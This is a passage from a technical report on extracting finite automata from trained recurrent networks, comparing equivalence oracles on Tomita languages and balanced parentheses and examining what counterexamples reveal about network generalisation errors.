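Weiss and colleagues avoid this explosion by starting with few regions and splitting one only when they have evidence that it is too coarse. The regions form a second automaton, called the region automaton here, which the oracle compares with the hypothesis. If the two automata differ, at least one of them misdescribes the network. The oracle works as follows:

1. Start with the network in its initial hidden state and the hypothesis in its start state.
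2. From the first hidden state found in each region, feed the network every symbol of the alphabet in turn. Move the hypothesis along the same transitions and record the region of each new hidden state. Do not continue from a region that has already been explored.
3. If the network and the hypothesis give different outputs along the way, return the string as a counterexample.
4. If two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the hypothesis, find a suffix that separates those two states. Run both strings on the network with this suffix added.
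5. If the network contradicts the hypothesis on either string, return that string as a counterexample. Otherwise, the network itself distinguishes the two hidden states, so split the region and start again from step 1.
6. If the exploration ends without a conflict, accept the hypothesis.

Suppose a network has learnt Tomita 3, and the partition has a separate region for each of the five states A to E. The oracle receives the four-state hypothesis, which merges B and D. It explores 1, 10 and 100 without a conflict, because two regions may correspond to one state of the hypothesis. It then feeds the network a 1 after 100. The network returns to the region of B, which the oracle first reached with 1, but the hypothesis moves to A. The states that the hypothesis reaches on 1 and 1001 differ on the suffix 0, so the oracle runs 10 and 10010. The network rejects both, but the hypothesis accepts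 10010, so 10010 is a counterexample. With breadth-first exploration, the oracle reaches this conflict after feeding the network eight symbols.

Step 5 can also reveal a fault in the partition. Suppose the whole space is one region. The strings ε and 1 then lead to the same region but to different states of the hypothesis, A and B. Adding the suffix 0 gives the strings 0 and 10. The network accepts 0 and rejects 10, as the hypothesis predicts, so the oracle splits the region.

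Weiss and colleagues split a region by training a support vector machine, a classifier that fits a boundary with a wide margin, to separate the new hidden state from the earlier ones. Each split adds one region. The classifier need not separate all the states correctly, because a later conflict can trigger another split.

The oracle returns only genuine counterexamples, because it always checks the network's output. L* adds states only when the network's outputs require them, so every state of the final automaton reflects a real difference in the network's behaviour. A poor partition can waste time or make the oracle miss an error, but it cannot add false states to the hypothesis.

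### How both automata can agree and be wrong

The oracle splits a region only after a conflict, and a coarse partition may produce none. Suppose the partition in the Tomita 3 example puts the hidden states for B and D in one region. The oracle reaches this region with 1 and explores both continuations. When 100 leads to the same region, the hypothesis is in its merged state again, so there is no conflict. The oracle does not continue from there, so it never feeds the network a 1 after 100. The finished region automaton has the same four states and eight transitions as the hypothesis, so the two are equivalent and both wrongly accept 10010.

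The risk of accepting a wrong hypothesis is greatest at the start. With one region and the one-state hypothesis for Tomita 3, the oracle tries ε, 0 and 1. The network accepts all three and the exploration ends, so the oracle accepts the hypothesis.

As a precaution, Weiss and colleagues give the oracle one accepted and one rejected string to check in every equivalence query. For Tomita 3, the rejected string could be 10, which refutes the one-state hypothesis. They also make the first split much finer than the later ones by dividing the space along the roughly ten dimensions in which the conflicting hidden states differ most. Ten such cuts produce up to 1,024 regions.

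These precautions reduce the risk but don't remove it. Of 54 extractions from networks trained on randomly generated regular languages, 36 produced an automaton for exactly the training language, but one produced a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly. Weiss and colleagues suggest a finer first split in such cases. They also state that agreement between the region automaton and the hypothesis does not guarantee that either is equivalent to the network.

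### Splitting regions with a hyperplane

Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, replace the trained classifier with a formula. For two conflicting hidden states h₁ and h₂, they place a flat boundary halfway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them:

z · x + b = 0, where z = h₂ − h₁ and b = −z · (h₁ + h₂)/2

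A hidden state x is on the positive side if it is closer to h₂ than to h₁. The boundary requires no training and always separates the two states that caused the conflict.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested the method on two common types of recurrent network, LSTMs and GRUs. The networks had 16 hidden units and were trained on 27 regular languages, including the seven Tomita languages. They limited each extraction to ten seconds. The extracted automaton agreed with the network on every test string for 25 of the 27 LSTMs and 23 of the 27 GRUs. On an LSTM trained on their version of Tomita 3, the method finished in 3.4 seconds with five regions and five states, while support vector machines took 8.1 seconds. Across all the languages, the new method was significantly faster for both types of network, although many runs continued until the time limit.

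The perfect scores were measured only on short strings. The test set contained every string of up to 15 symbols for two-letter alphabets, or up to 10 for three-letter ones, and the networks had trained on strings from the same range. The oracle also compares the hypothesis with the network on strings in order, up to the longest training length. For two letters there are only 65,535 such strings, so part of the oracle's success may come from near-exhaustive testing rather than from the partition. Wickramasinghe and colleagues write that if a network has perfect training and test accuracy, the extracted automaton represents the training language exactly, but their experiments don't test this claim on longer strings.

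The worst result was for the language of strings whose fifth symbol from the right is a 1. Its minimal automaton has 32 states because it has to remember the last five symbols. The LSTM classified 99% of the strings correctly, but when time ran out after ten seconds, the automaton learned from it had 28 states and agreed with the network on only 68%.

### Whether hidden states cluster by automaton state

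Both oracles work best if hidden states that behave alike lie close together. Muškardin tested this assumption, known as the clustering hypothesis, on 1,350 networks trained on 59 regular languages, including Tomita 3. He excluded networks with an accuracy below 80%. For each remaining network, he ran validation strings through the network and the training language's minimal automaton in parallel, and labelled every hidden state with the automaton's current state. He then grouped the hidden states with standard clustering algorithms, without using the labels.

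He measured the quality of a cluster by its ambiguity:

amb = −Σ p(q) log p(q)

Here p(q) is the share of the cluster's hidden states that carry label q, and the base of the logarithm is the number of automaton states. An ambiguity of 0 means the cluster's hidden states all belong to one automaton state, and 1 means they are spread evenly over all the automaton states. For Tomita 3, a cluster split equally between states B and D has an ambiguity of 0.43.

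These are the numbers of networks for which each method produced only unambiguous clusters. The last column covers 600 networks trained on context-free languages, such as balanced parentheses, and gives ranges because Muškardin labelled their states in three ways:

| Method | Regular languages (of 1,350) | Context-free languages (of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| k-means, one cluster per automaton state | 49 | 0–9 |
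| k-means, eight clusters per automaton state | 783 | 10–16 |
| Mean shift, narrowest setting | 1,331 | 66–260 |
| Logistic regression, trained on the labels | 1,235 | 30–43 |

K-means assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. With one cluster per automaton state, it nearly always grouped together hidden states that belong to different automaton states, which is the fault that hides the difference between B and D. With eight times as many clusters, it succeeded for 58% of the networks. Muškardin infers that the networks learn non-minimal representations, in which several groups of hidden states represent the same automaton state.

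Mean shift looks better than it is because many of its clusters contain only a few points, and small clusters are easily unambiguous. It produced 391 clusters on average from about 2,500 hidden states, and more than 1,400 in the worst cases. Logistic regression shows that flat boundaries between the automaton states usually exist, but it needs the labels, which a tester rarely has. An earlier version of the work, *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023), also reports that the choice of clustering method and its settings greatly affects the result.

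On regular languages, more accurate networks had less ambiguous clusters, with a correlation of −0.80. The clusters therefore tend to be most ambiguous in networks that have generalised badly, where testing has the most errors to find. Part of the correlation may come from the labels, which describe what the network should have learnt. A network that consistently treats two automaton states as one gets ambiguous clusters even if they describe its own behaviour perfectly.

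On context-free languages the correlation disappeared (−0.01), and even accurate networks rarely had unambiguous clusters. Similarly, when Weiss and colleagues used k-means with up to 100 clusters to extract automata for balanced parentheses, the automata only roughly resembled the language up to a nesting depth of three. Muškardin concludes that clustering alone should not be the basis for analysing recurrent networks. The refinement-based oracle relies less on clustering because it can correct a partition during the search, but only where a conflict reveals the fault.

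### What white-box search can see, and what access it needs

White-box search can detect progress that does not yet affect the output. In the combination lock with 28 symbols and a secret sequence of five, a tester who sees only outputs needs about 17 million tries. If the hidden states after each correct symbol fall into different regions, the white-box oracle continues from each new region, and the five steps take at most 5 × 28 = 140 symbols, plus the exploration of other regions. Even with 1,024 regions, the whole exploration takes at most 28,672 symbols.

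The advantage depends on the partition. The oracle explores each region from only the first hidden state it finds there, so it may miss the lock if two steps of the lock fall into the same region, or if an unrelated string reaches one of the lock's regions first. Every state of the hypothesis can still agree with the network, so no conflict forces the oracle to split the region.

To run the search, the tester must be able to read the hidden state after every symbol and continue from a stored one. In an LSTM, the hidden state includes the memory vector, and in a network with several layers it includes the vectors of all layers. The tester doesn't need the weights or the training data, but an interface that returns only labels is not enough. The method does not apply directly to transformers. A tester who used a recurrent imitation of the transformer, as Zhang and colleagues did, would be searching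 the imitation's hidden states, and the imitation may lack some of the transformer's errors and have others of its own.

A tester with access to the hidden states can use both white-box search and guided tests. Guided tests are worth running on any hypothesis the white-box oracle accepts, because they do not depend on the partition and have refuted such hypotheses before.

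## What the comparison experiments found

Most of the evidence that guided tests find counterexamples that other oracles miss comes from one set of experiments, which Muškardin and colleagues published in 2022 and Muškardin reported again in his thesis two years later. The experiments compared guided tests with the PAC oracle, which draws random words, and the refinement-based oracle, which searches the network's hidden states.

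In the thesis, Muškardin examines which oracle leads to the largest final automaton, treating size as a measure of accuracy. Muškardin also checks whether guided tests can refute automata that the other two oracles have accepted. The second result is easier to interpret because a counterexample proves an automaton wrong whatever its size.

### Networks, settings and time limit

The experiments used LSTMs and GRUs. In the main comparison, every network had two hidden layers of 50 units, which is tiny by current standards. Muškardin generated labelled strings from the automaton of each training language, set aside a fifth of them for validation, and trained each network until it classified all the training and validation strings correctly.

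All three oracles worked with L*, and each extraction was limited to 500 seconds on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The PAC oracle allowed an error of at most ε = 0.001, with a probability of at most δ = 0.01 of exceeding it. It drew words of 4 to 20 symbols, with every length equally likely. Muškardin repeated the experiments and reported one run per case, chosen because it was close to the average.

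Muškardin used the same learning algorithm throughout, but ran the refinement-based oracle with its original code and the guided tests with AALpy. Under a time limit, this difference can change the final automaton because a faster program completes more rounds.

### Results on the seven Tomita languages

The descriptions below follow *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022), with its letters a and b written as 1 and 0. The third column gives the size of each training language's minimal automaton. The last three columns give the number of states in the final hypothesis, with the number of counterexamples in brackets.

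| Language | Strings it contains | States needed | Refinement-based | PAC | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1 | Only 1s | 2 | 2 (1) | 25 (4) | 46 (11) |
| Tomita 2 | Repetitions of 10 | 3 | 3 (2) | 8 (3) | 44 (11) |
| Tomita 3 | No odd run of 1s directly before an odd run of 0s | 5 | 5 (3) | 5 (3) | 3,945 (85) |
| Tomita 4 | No three 1s in a row | 4 | 4 (1) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) |
| Tomita 5 | An even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 | 5 (3) | 32 (6) | 4,953 (115) |
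| Tomita 6 | Numbers of 0s and 1s that differ by a multiple of 3 | 3 | 11,975 (67) | 318 (6) | 15,084 (121) |
| Tomita 7 | A block of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any of them empty | 5 | 2 (1) | 5 (1) | 33 (7) |

Guided testing produced the largest automaton for six languages and tied with the others on Tomita 4. L* separates two states only when the network's outputs differ, so an automaton with more states than the training language needs means the network made at least one error. Guided testing exposed errors this way in six of the seven networks, and the PAC oracle did so in four.

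Muškardin writes that the refinement-based oracle found network errors only for Tomita 6. It may also have found one for Tomita 5, since its final model in the table has five states and the language needs four. A different way of counting states does not seem to explain the extra state. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) gives the Tomita automata three to six states instead of two to five, perhaps because it counts a separate start state, but with that convention the refinement-based model of Tomita 1 would have three states, and it has two.

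The two-state model of Tomita 7 is wrong, because no automaton with two states can represent that language. By the bound n + m − 2 from the beginning of the report, the model differs from the five-state automaton on some string of at most five symbols. Only 63 strings are that short, so if the network classified them correctly, testing them all would have refuted the model in a fraction of a second. The PAC oracle reached five states on the same language with a single counterexample. The refinement-based oracle therefore stopped far too early, probably because its partition of the hidden states was too coarse to produce a conflict.

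On Tomita 6, by contrast, the refinement-based oracle's model reached 11,975 states and the PAC oracle's only 318. Searching the hidden states can evidently find many errors once the first conflicts have refined the partition. Neither of these two oracles is clearly better, since the PAC oracle's model was larger on Tomita 1, 2, 5 and 7, smaller on Tomita 6, and the same size on Tomita 3 and 4.

The guided models have between 33 and 46 states for Tomita 1, 2 and 7, but thousands for Tomita 3, 5 and 6. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* points out that Tomita 5 and 6 contain roughly as many strings as they exclude, unlike Tomita 1, 2 and 7. Both also require the network to keep count through the whole string, since every symbol changes the state and there is no trap state. This may leave more room for errors, but it cannot be the whole explanation,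 because Tomita 3 has a trap state and its guided model still has 3,945 states.

### Refuting finished models of balanced parentheses

For the second question, Muškardin ran learning to completion with the refinement-based and PAC oracles on a network trained on balanced parentheses, then ran guided tests on the automata they had accepted. Each oracle had found only two counterexamples. The refinement-based oracle found )) and (()) in a total of half a second. The PAC oracle found dnhugps)bch) after 8 tests and om(a(jvu)) after 2,163.

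The thesis lists six further counterexamples for each combination of model and guided method:

| Model accepted by | Guided method | Effort per counterexample | Average | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement-based oracle | Random-W | 0.39–4.77 seconds | 3.2 seconds | ((ik()fa)) |
| Refinement-based oracle | Transition-focus | 0.01–0.03 seconds | 0.02 seconds | (()(()())()pu) |
| PAC oracle | Random-W | 15–354 tests | 166 tests | ((isr(t)u)) |
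| PAC oracle | Transition-focus | 1–14 tests | 7 tests | ((()p)) |

Both oracles had therefore accepted wrong models, and guided tests revealed the errors within seconds. Transition-focus was the fastest, but Muškardin designed it for this kind of language.

He says the counterexamples to the refinement-based model are often network errors, but most of the listed strings appear to be hypothesis errors. Of the 24 strings in the four lists, 23 are correctly balanced and nested three to five levels deep, so a training language with a depth limit of five contains them. The exception, a((j)))e)(((, is unbalanced. The two oracles' earlier counterexamples were at most two levels deep. The simplest explanation is that their models rejected deeper nesting and the network correctly accepted it. This is an inference, because the lists do not include the network's outputs.

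The PAC oracle's settings explain why it stopped where it did. It tested random words of 4 to 20 symbols over a 28-symbol alphabet. About one such word in 1,300 is balanced and at least two levels deep, which is consistent with the 2,163 tests needed to find the second counterexample. Only about one in 170,000 is balanced and at least three levels deep, so the 6,685 tests in round 3 had roughly a 4% chance of including one.

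Muškardin compares the 166 tests with 1,000, the average number that random testing would need to refute a model with an error of exactly ε. If the model failed only on words nested at least three levels deep, random testing would need about 170,000 tests, so his comparison understates the gain. However, uniform random words are a weak baseline for this language. A sampler that drew brackets half the time would reach three levels about once in 148 words of 12 symbols. It could have matched random-W without using the hypothesis, but it could not have matched transition-focus.

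### Tomita 3 round by round

Muškardin also followed one run of each black-box method on a network trained on Tomita 3. The fourth column lists the largest number of tests the PAC formula allows in each round for ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01.

| Round | PAC: states | PAC: tests to refute | Allowed by the formula | Guided: states | Guided: tests to refute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 5,299 | 1 | 4 |
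| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5,992 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 33,929 | 6,685 | 5 | 1,428 |
| 4 | 21 | 20,143 | 7,378 | 26 | 11 |
| 5 | 25 | 30,111 | 8,071 | 39 | 124 |
| 6 | 46 | accepted | 8,765 | 257 | 12 |
| 7 | – | – | – | 291 | 4 |
| 8 | – | – | – | 316 | 9 |
| 9 | – | – | – | 346 | 13 |
| 10 | – | – | – | 431 | none listed |

Guided testing and random testing both led to the correct five-state automaton almost at once. Refuting that automaton required finding a word that the network misclassified, which took 1,428 guided tests or 33,929 random ones. In total, 1,610 guided tests led to a hypothesis with 431 states, and 84,196 random tests led to one with 46.

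Round 3 is the only late round in which both methods tested the same hypothesis. Guided testing was 24 times faster in that round, but waiting times for rare events vary widely. If both methods had the same chance of success on every test, guided testing would still be at least 24 times faster in about 4% of such comparisons, so this one comparison is only suggestive. Muškardin's statement that the printed runs are close to the average strengthens the result, although he gives neither the number of repetitions nor the spread.

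Test length may explain part of the difference. The random words had at most 20 symbols. The guided tests may have been longer, but the thesis doesn't give their walk length. It does note that the networks generalised very accurately up to the length of their training strings. If the errors are mostly in longer strings, random sampling with longer words might have found them sooner. Using the same distribution of lengths for both methods would separate the effect of length from that of guidance.

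### Numbers that do not fit together

The three large test counts for the PAC oracle are impossible under the stated settings. In round 3, the oracle should have stopped after 6,685 tests and accepted the five-state automaton, but the table lists a counterexample found after 33,929 tests. Rounds 4 and 5 also exceed their limits. The thesis describes the formula's value as the maximum number of tests in a round and does not explain the excess.

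The numbers cannot be running totals, because they fall from round 3 to round 4. They also don't seem to be counts of symbols, even though 33,929 symbols would make only about 2,800 words of average length. If they were, round 2 would have needed just three symbols, but the shortest counterexample to the four-state hypothesis that merges B and D has five.

A second discrepancy is that the final PAC model of Tomita 3 has 5 states in the comparison of the seven languages but 46 in the round-by-round run. A smaller ε in the round-by-round run would explain both discrepancies. Round 3 could include 33,929 tests only if ε were below 0.0002, a fifth of the stated value. With the stated value, the oracle would usually have stopped at five states, because the 6,685 tests allowed would find a counterexample in only about 18% of runs if finding one takes 34,000 tests on average. The different model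 sizes could also arise if the two experiments used differently trained networks, but that would not explain why the test counts exceed the limit.

The guided results for Tomita 3 vary as well. The text of the thesis gives 60 and 350 states for the two hypotheses after the correct one, but the round-by-round table gives 26 and 39. The last hypothesis has 431 states in the table and 3,945 in the comparison of the seven languages. These figures probably come from different runs, and the table may simply stop at round 10.

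None of this biases the comparison in favour of guided testing. If the PAC oracle did run with a smaller ε, it had more tests than the thesis states and still found fewer counterexamples. But the exact ratios between the methods are doubtful until someone reruns the experiments with the stated settings, which the public code makes possible.

### Why a larger model is not always a more accurate one

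The number of states in an L* hypothesis is a lower bound on the number of distinguishable states in the network, as long as the network resets properly and answers consistently. A hypothesis with 3,945 states therefore proves that the network has at least that many, so the five-state models of Tomita 3 were incorrect for any such network.

Size does not show how often a model is wrong, however. Suppose a network accepts every string of 0s and 1s except 11. The learner's first hypothesis has one state and accepts everything, so it is wrong about a single string. The counterexample 11 leads to a hypothesis with three states:

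| State | Access sequence | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ε | A | B | accept |
| B | 1 | A | C | accept |
| C | 11 | A | A | reject |

This hypothesis also rejects 011, 0011 and infinitely many other strings that the network accepts. It misclassifies one in seven long random strings, although it has three states and its predecessor had only one. The counterexample 011 then adds the fourth and last state, which makes the model exact. If a time limit stopped the learner before this last round, it would return the three-state model, which is far less accurate than the one-state model.

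Something similar could happen after a network error on Tomita 3. If it typically takes 33,929 tests to find a disagreement, the five-state automaton disagrees with the network on about 0.003% of random words of 4 to 20 symbols. That is far below the PAC oracle's limit of 0.1%, so accepting the automaton would have been consistent with the guarantee. The thesis does not report how often the models with 431 or 3,945 states disagree with the network on the same words. They reproduce network errors that the five-state automaton misses, but they may also disagree with the network on other words.

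The results from TAYSIR, the 2023 competition, show how loosely size and accuracy can be related. Muškardin and colleagues used the same method there and could compare their models on a hidden test set:

| Network | Smaller model | What a larger model added |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 200 states, 0.12% error | 7,708 states, 0.075% error |
| Dataset 2 | 8 states, no errors | Stronger testing led to 10 states |
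| Dataset 6 | 18 states, 0.0002% error | Stronger testing led to many more states |

For dataset 1, the larger model had almost 39 times as many states as the smaller one but reduced errors by less than 40%. For dataset 2, the smaller model already classified the whole test set correctly, so the test could not show any improvement. The larger model's two extra states still describe real behavior of the network, but on strings that were not in the test set.

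The 500-second time limit makes size even harder to interpret. Muškardin does not report which runs reached it, but those that produced thousands of states probably did. If so, their sizes depend on the computer and the program as well as on the network. The difference between 11,975 and 15,084 states on Tomita 6 could come from the speed of the two implementations alone. A gap like that between 5 and 3,945 is too large for speed to explain, particularly if the smaller run ended because its oracle had accepted the model.

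Muškardin acknowledges that size is not an ideal measure, because each of two models may capture behaviour that the other misses, so he adds the falsification tests. He also mentions precision and recall, which measure how well the set of strings a model accepts matches a known language. If that language were the training language, a model would score lower for reproducing the network's errors. A better check would run all the final models and the network on the same new strings and report how often each model disagrees with the network at each string length.

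### Replications and related results

No one appears to have independently replicated the three-way comparison. The closest results come from work with other aims, and they match some of its findings.

Several groups have found Tomita 6 unusually difficult. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, the network trained on Tomita 6 was the only one of seven that did not reach 100% accuracy on the development set, with 99.94%. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) describes a white-box method that learns a discrete code for the hidden state and then minimises the resulting machine. The minimised machines matched the known minimal automata for every Tomita language except the sixth. The very large models of Tomita 6 therefore plausibly reflect a real difficulty in training, and not just a peculiarity of one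 network.

The small automata in such studies are consistent with the guided results. Wickramasinghe and colleagues, for example, extracted a five-state automaton from an LSTM trained on Tomita 3, but they checked it only on strings of at most 15 symbols and ran no guided tests. A network can match the automaton on all of those strings and still make the kind of error that took 1,428 guided tests to find.

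The TAYSIR competition partly tests whether the growth in size depends on how Muškardin trained his networks, because the organisers supplied networks they had already trained. Of the eleven networks in the yes/no track, five behaved like automata with 8, 9, 5, 5 and 2 states. Thorough testing therefore does not always produce automata with thousands of states. But the competition entry came from Muškardin's own group, and they did not run the PAC and refinement-based oracles on those networks, so the results don't show how the three oracles compare.

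## What the counterexamples show about the network's generalisation

A counterexample proves that the hypothesis and the network disagree about one string. To learn how the network generalises, the tester has to work out whether the hypothesis or the network is wrong, what the string has in common with other failures, and how often such failures occur.

### From one string to a pattern

If the training language is known, the tester first runs that language's automaton on the counterexample to find out whether the hypothesis or the network misclassified it.

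Suppose a network has learnt Tomita 3 except that it treats every run of seven or more 1s as even. Testing the five-state hypothesis finds the counterexample 0011111110. The network accepts this string, but it is not in the language because a single 0 follows seven 1s.

The tester then shortens the string by removing parts of it for as long as the network still misclassifies the result. Removing one symbol at a time can get stuck. For example, deleting a single 1 from 1111111110, which has nine 1s, leaves an even run of 1s, which the network classifies correctly. It is better to remove loops, which are parts of the string that return the training-language automaton to the state it was in before reading them, because this leaves the correct output unchanged. In 0011111110, 00 is a loop in state A, and removing it leaves 11111110, which the network still misclassifies. Removing the loop 11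 as well leaves 111110, which the network correctly rejects, so the tester keeps the eight-symbol string.

The tester then compares the short string with the training data. If no training string had more than seven symbols, nothing in the data contradicted the network's rule. Longer training strings are more likely to include some that contradict it. The network misclassifies 0.55% of all strings of 20 symbols, so 10,000 random training strings of that length would include about 55 that contradict its rule. If the network still followed the rule after training on those strings, it would have failed to learn from them.

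Whether a string counts as a network error depends on the reference automaton. Muškardin generated his balanced-parentheses data from automata that limit the nesting depth, for example to five. An automaton with that limit rejects a balanced string with six levels, so accepting the string counts as an error even though it is correct under the usual rule for parentheses. He found that his networks learnt mostly the same language whatever the limit was, so some of these "errors" may be sensible generalisations.

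### Long strings and near misses

Many network errors appear only on strings longer than the training strings, but not every network has such errors. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) found that the loss usually does not rise much with length. Exceptions included transformers on Parity and modular arithmetic, and a recurrent network on Majority.

Failures can also begin far beyond the lengths a tester would normally try. *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages* (2025) examined recurrent networks on ω-regular languages, the counterpart of regular languages for infinitely long sequences. On 92.6% of the tasks, the networks generalised perfectly or almost perfectly. On two other tasks, accuracy was perfect on sequences somewhat longer than those in training, then dropped to 50% at lengths of about 300 on one and 345 on the other. Random-W tests with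 short access sequences and walks of 20 symbols would never reach such lengths. Both networks had shown signs of trouble during training, when their validation accuracy swung or fell from 100% to 50%.

A tester can find where a failure starts by testing a single pattern at every length. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) does this for the non-regular language aⁿbⁿ (n a's followed by n b's). Its test set covers every n up to 1,000 more than the largest n in the training data. For the faulty Tomita 3 network, a tester could run 1ⁿ0 for every n up to 1,000. The network would be right for n = 1, 3 and 5 and wrong for every odd n from 7 on, from which the tester could infer almost all of its rule.

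Tests on short strings can also miss errors if few of the strings are difficult. *MLRegTest* (van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark of 1,800 regular languages with four kinds of test set. The test strings are either within the training length or longer, and either random or arranged in near-miss pairs, in which a single edit turns a string in the language into one outside it. Networks generally did worse on the near-miss pairs, and van der Poel and colleagues warn that good results on random strings can mislead researchers into believing that a network has generalised correctly.

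Random strings are near misses more often in some languages than in others. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* points out that in Tomita 5, flipping any symbol of an even-length string can turn a member into a non-member or the reverse. Half of all random tests are therefore near misses if even and odd lengths are equally common. Tomita 1 contains only strings of 1s, so a string outside it is a near miss only if it has exactly one 0. Only about one in 52,000 random strings of 20 symbols has exactly one 0, so a network that overlooks a single 0 could pass thousands of random tests.

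Van der Poel and colleagues also found that the size of a language's minimal automaton is a rather poor predictor of how hard the language is to learn. Networks had trouble with periodic languages, which, like Parity, require counting in cycles, and did better with rules about adjacent symbols than with rules about distant ones. A failure on one long run of 1s is therefore a reason to check other cases where the network has to count.

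### Errors that the hypothesis already contains

Once the learner revises the hypothesis to reproduce the faulty rule about runs of 1s, strings such as 11111110 are no longer counterexamples. The revised hypothesis has 10 states and matches the network exactly, so all further tests pass.

To recover these errors, the tester compares the hypothesis with the training-language automaton. A program runs both automata in parallel and explores every pair of states they can reach together. Whenever one accepts and the other rejects, the string that led there is a candidate for a network error. The comparison doesn't use the network, and it takes a fraction of a second because there are few pairs to explore: at most 50 for automata with 10 and 5 states, and at most 1,750 for automata with 350 and 5 states. A breadth-first search finds one of the shortest candidates first.

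The tester must then run each candidate on the network. If the network agrees with the hypothesis, the candidate is a real network error. If the network agrees with the training language, the candidate is a counterexample to the hypothesis, and the tester returns it to the learner, which can use it to improve the hypothesis.

Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, make this comparison in every round of learning. They look for strings that the hypothesis accepts and a specification forbids, and use random tests only when there are none. They trained 30 networks on random automata with up to 30 states and checked them against 138 specifications, each more permissive than the training language. They compared this procedure with random sampling and with learning a complete automaton before checking it:

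| Method | Specifications for which it found an error | Average time | Average length of the failing string | Average runs of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 122 | 92 seconds | 111 symbols | 286,063 |
| Learning first, then checking | 30 | 444 seconds | 7 symbols | 3,701,916 |
| Checking in every round | 109 | 21 seconds | 11 symbols | 28,318 |

Random sampling found errors for slightly more specifications, but it needed ten times as many runs and returned strings ten times as long. Shortening those strings afterwards would have reduced the difference in length.

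Short counterexamples are easier to interpret. In a second experiment, the networks had to recognise chains of contacts between people, as in contact tracing. The new procedure found counterexamples averaging two symbols, compared with 13.1 for random sampling. A chain of two is a pair of people, so the counterexample identifies a contact that never took place.

### Families of errors from loops

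A loop that the tester removes to shorten a string can also be repeated to lengthen it. Khmelnitsky and colleagues found that one network wrongly accepted the string a, b, c, e, e, whose first four symbols form a loop in the learned automaton. They ran the network on strings that repeat this loop 1 to 100 times before the final e, and it wrongly accepted all of them.

They automated the search as follows:

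1. Combine the specification and the hypothesis into one automaton that tracks the state of both.
2. Split the failing string w into two parts, w₁ and w₂, in every possible way.
3. For each split, find the loops ℓ that start and end in the state reached by w₁.
4. Run the network on w₁ℓⁿw₂ for every n from 1 to 100.
5. Report a family, which they call a "faulty flow", if more than 20 of these strings are errors.

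Because the loop returns each automaton to the state it started from, repeating it changes neither the correct output nor the hypothesis's prediction. A single error therefore gives a prediction about infinitely many strings, which can be tested by running the network on a hundred of them. The procedure found families for 81 of 109 errors.

However, a threshold of 20 in 100 is low. If a network's answers on very long strings are no better than guessing, about half the strings in step 4 will be errors whichever loop the tester repeats. The family then shows only that the network fails on long strings, not that the loop causes the errors. The tester can check whether the loop matters by repeating other loops to produce strings of similar length. The a, b, c, e family is stronger evidence because the errors begin with the shortest strings and never stop.

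The faulty Tomita 3 network has several families of counterexamples. Repeating 11 within the run of 1s in 11111110 gives runs of 9, 11 and 13 ones, and repeatedly adding 00 at the end gives runs of 3, 5 and 7 zeros. The network misclassifies all of these strings. Together with its correct answer on 111110, these errors suggest that it treats long runs of 1s as even in length. The tester can check this rule on new strings, such as 110011111111100011.

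### Why one error can add hundreds of states

In the Tomita 3 run Muškardin describes, the model grew from 5 states to 60 after the first network error was found, and to 350 in the next hypothesis. The model can grow this fast because L* tries each new suffix after every known prefix, so one counterexample can expose errors in parts of the network that no test has reached.

The size of the jump also shows that the learner added several suffixes from the same counterexample, either at once or by processing it repeatedly. With yes/no outputs, k columns allow at most 2^k different rows. The five-state hypothesis needs only three columns, whereas 60 states need at least six and 350 need at least nine.

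The number of new states does not measure how many strings the network misclassifies. The rule about runs of 1s misclassifies infinitely many strings but adds only five states, because the automaton only has to count to six and every run of six or more 1s is treated as even. If the network had instead learnt Tomita 3 perfectly except for one string of 20 symbols, an exact model would need 26 states, the original five plus one for each of the string's 21 prefixes, including the empty one. A single misclassified string could therefore explain the growth from 5 to 60 states only if it had at least 54 symbols. The network more likely made many related errors.

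The number of states also doesn't measure the complexity of the network's internal rule. If the network treated runs as even only once they reached 346 ones, the exact model would have 350 states, but the rule would still be simple to describe. A network could produce this behaviour with one hidden value that changes a little with each 1 and eventually crosses a threshold. A finite automaton has no such value, so it needs a separate state for every step. The 350 states in Muškardin's model therefore prove that the network's outputs distinguish at least 350 situations, but not that the network stores 350 separate facts.

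### What longer training changes

The number of states can also depend on how long the network has trained. Merrill and Tsilivis, in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, trained simple recurrent networks on the Tomita languages and kept training them after they reached 100% accuracy. At different points in training, they built a tree of prefixes and merged those with the same output and nearly identical hidden states. For Tomita 1 to 6, the number of states left after merging tended to fall as training continued, though it sometimes rose sharply. For Tomita 6, a network trained for 2 epochs (passes through the training data) and one trained for 20 were both perfectly accurate on the development set, but the researchers could recover the correct automaton from far fewer strings after 20 epochs.

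They conclude that training merges redundant states, meaning several internal versions of what should be one state. An L* hypothesis doesn't show this redundancy. Even if a network had a hundred internal versions of each Tomita 3 state, L* would find five states as long as every version behaved correctly.

Longer training could still reduce network errors if some of these versions behave slightly differently after long inputs. Merrill and Tsilivis did not test this with guided search. They trained on strings of 100 symbols and checked accuracy on 1,000 strings of 200 symbols, which could easily miss an error as rare as Muškardin's. They offer several explanations for the merging, including that larger weights push the hidden units towards fixed extreme values, but present them as speculation. More training does not always help, since one of the two unstable ω-regular networks reached 100%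 validation accuracy before falling to 50%. Running the same guided tests on one network after 2, 5, 10 and 20 epochs would measure the effect of longer training directly.

### Errors that exist and errors that occur often

One counterexample is enough to prove that an error exists. How often it occurs depends on which strings the network receives. For the network that treats long runs of 1s as even, these are the numbers of misclassified strings at different lengths:

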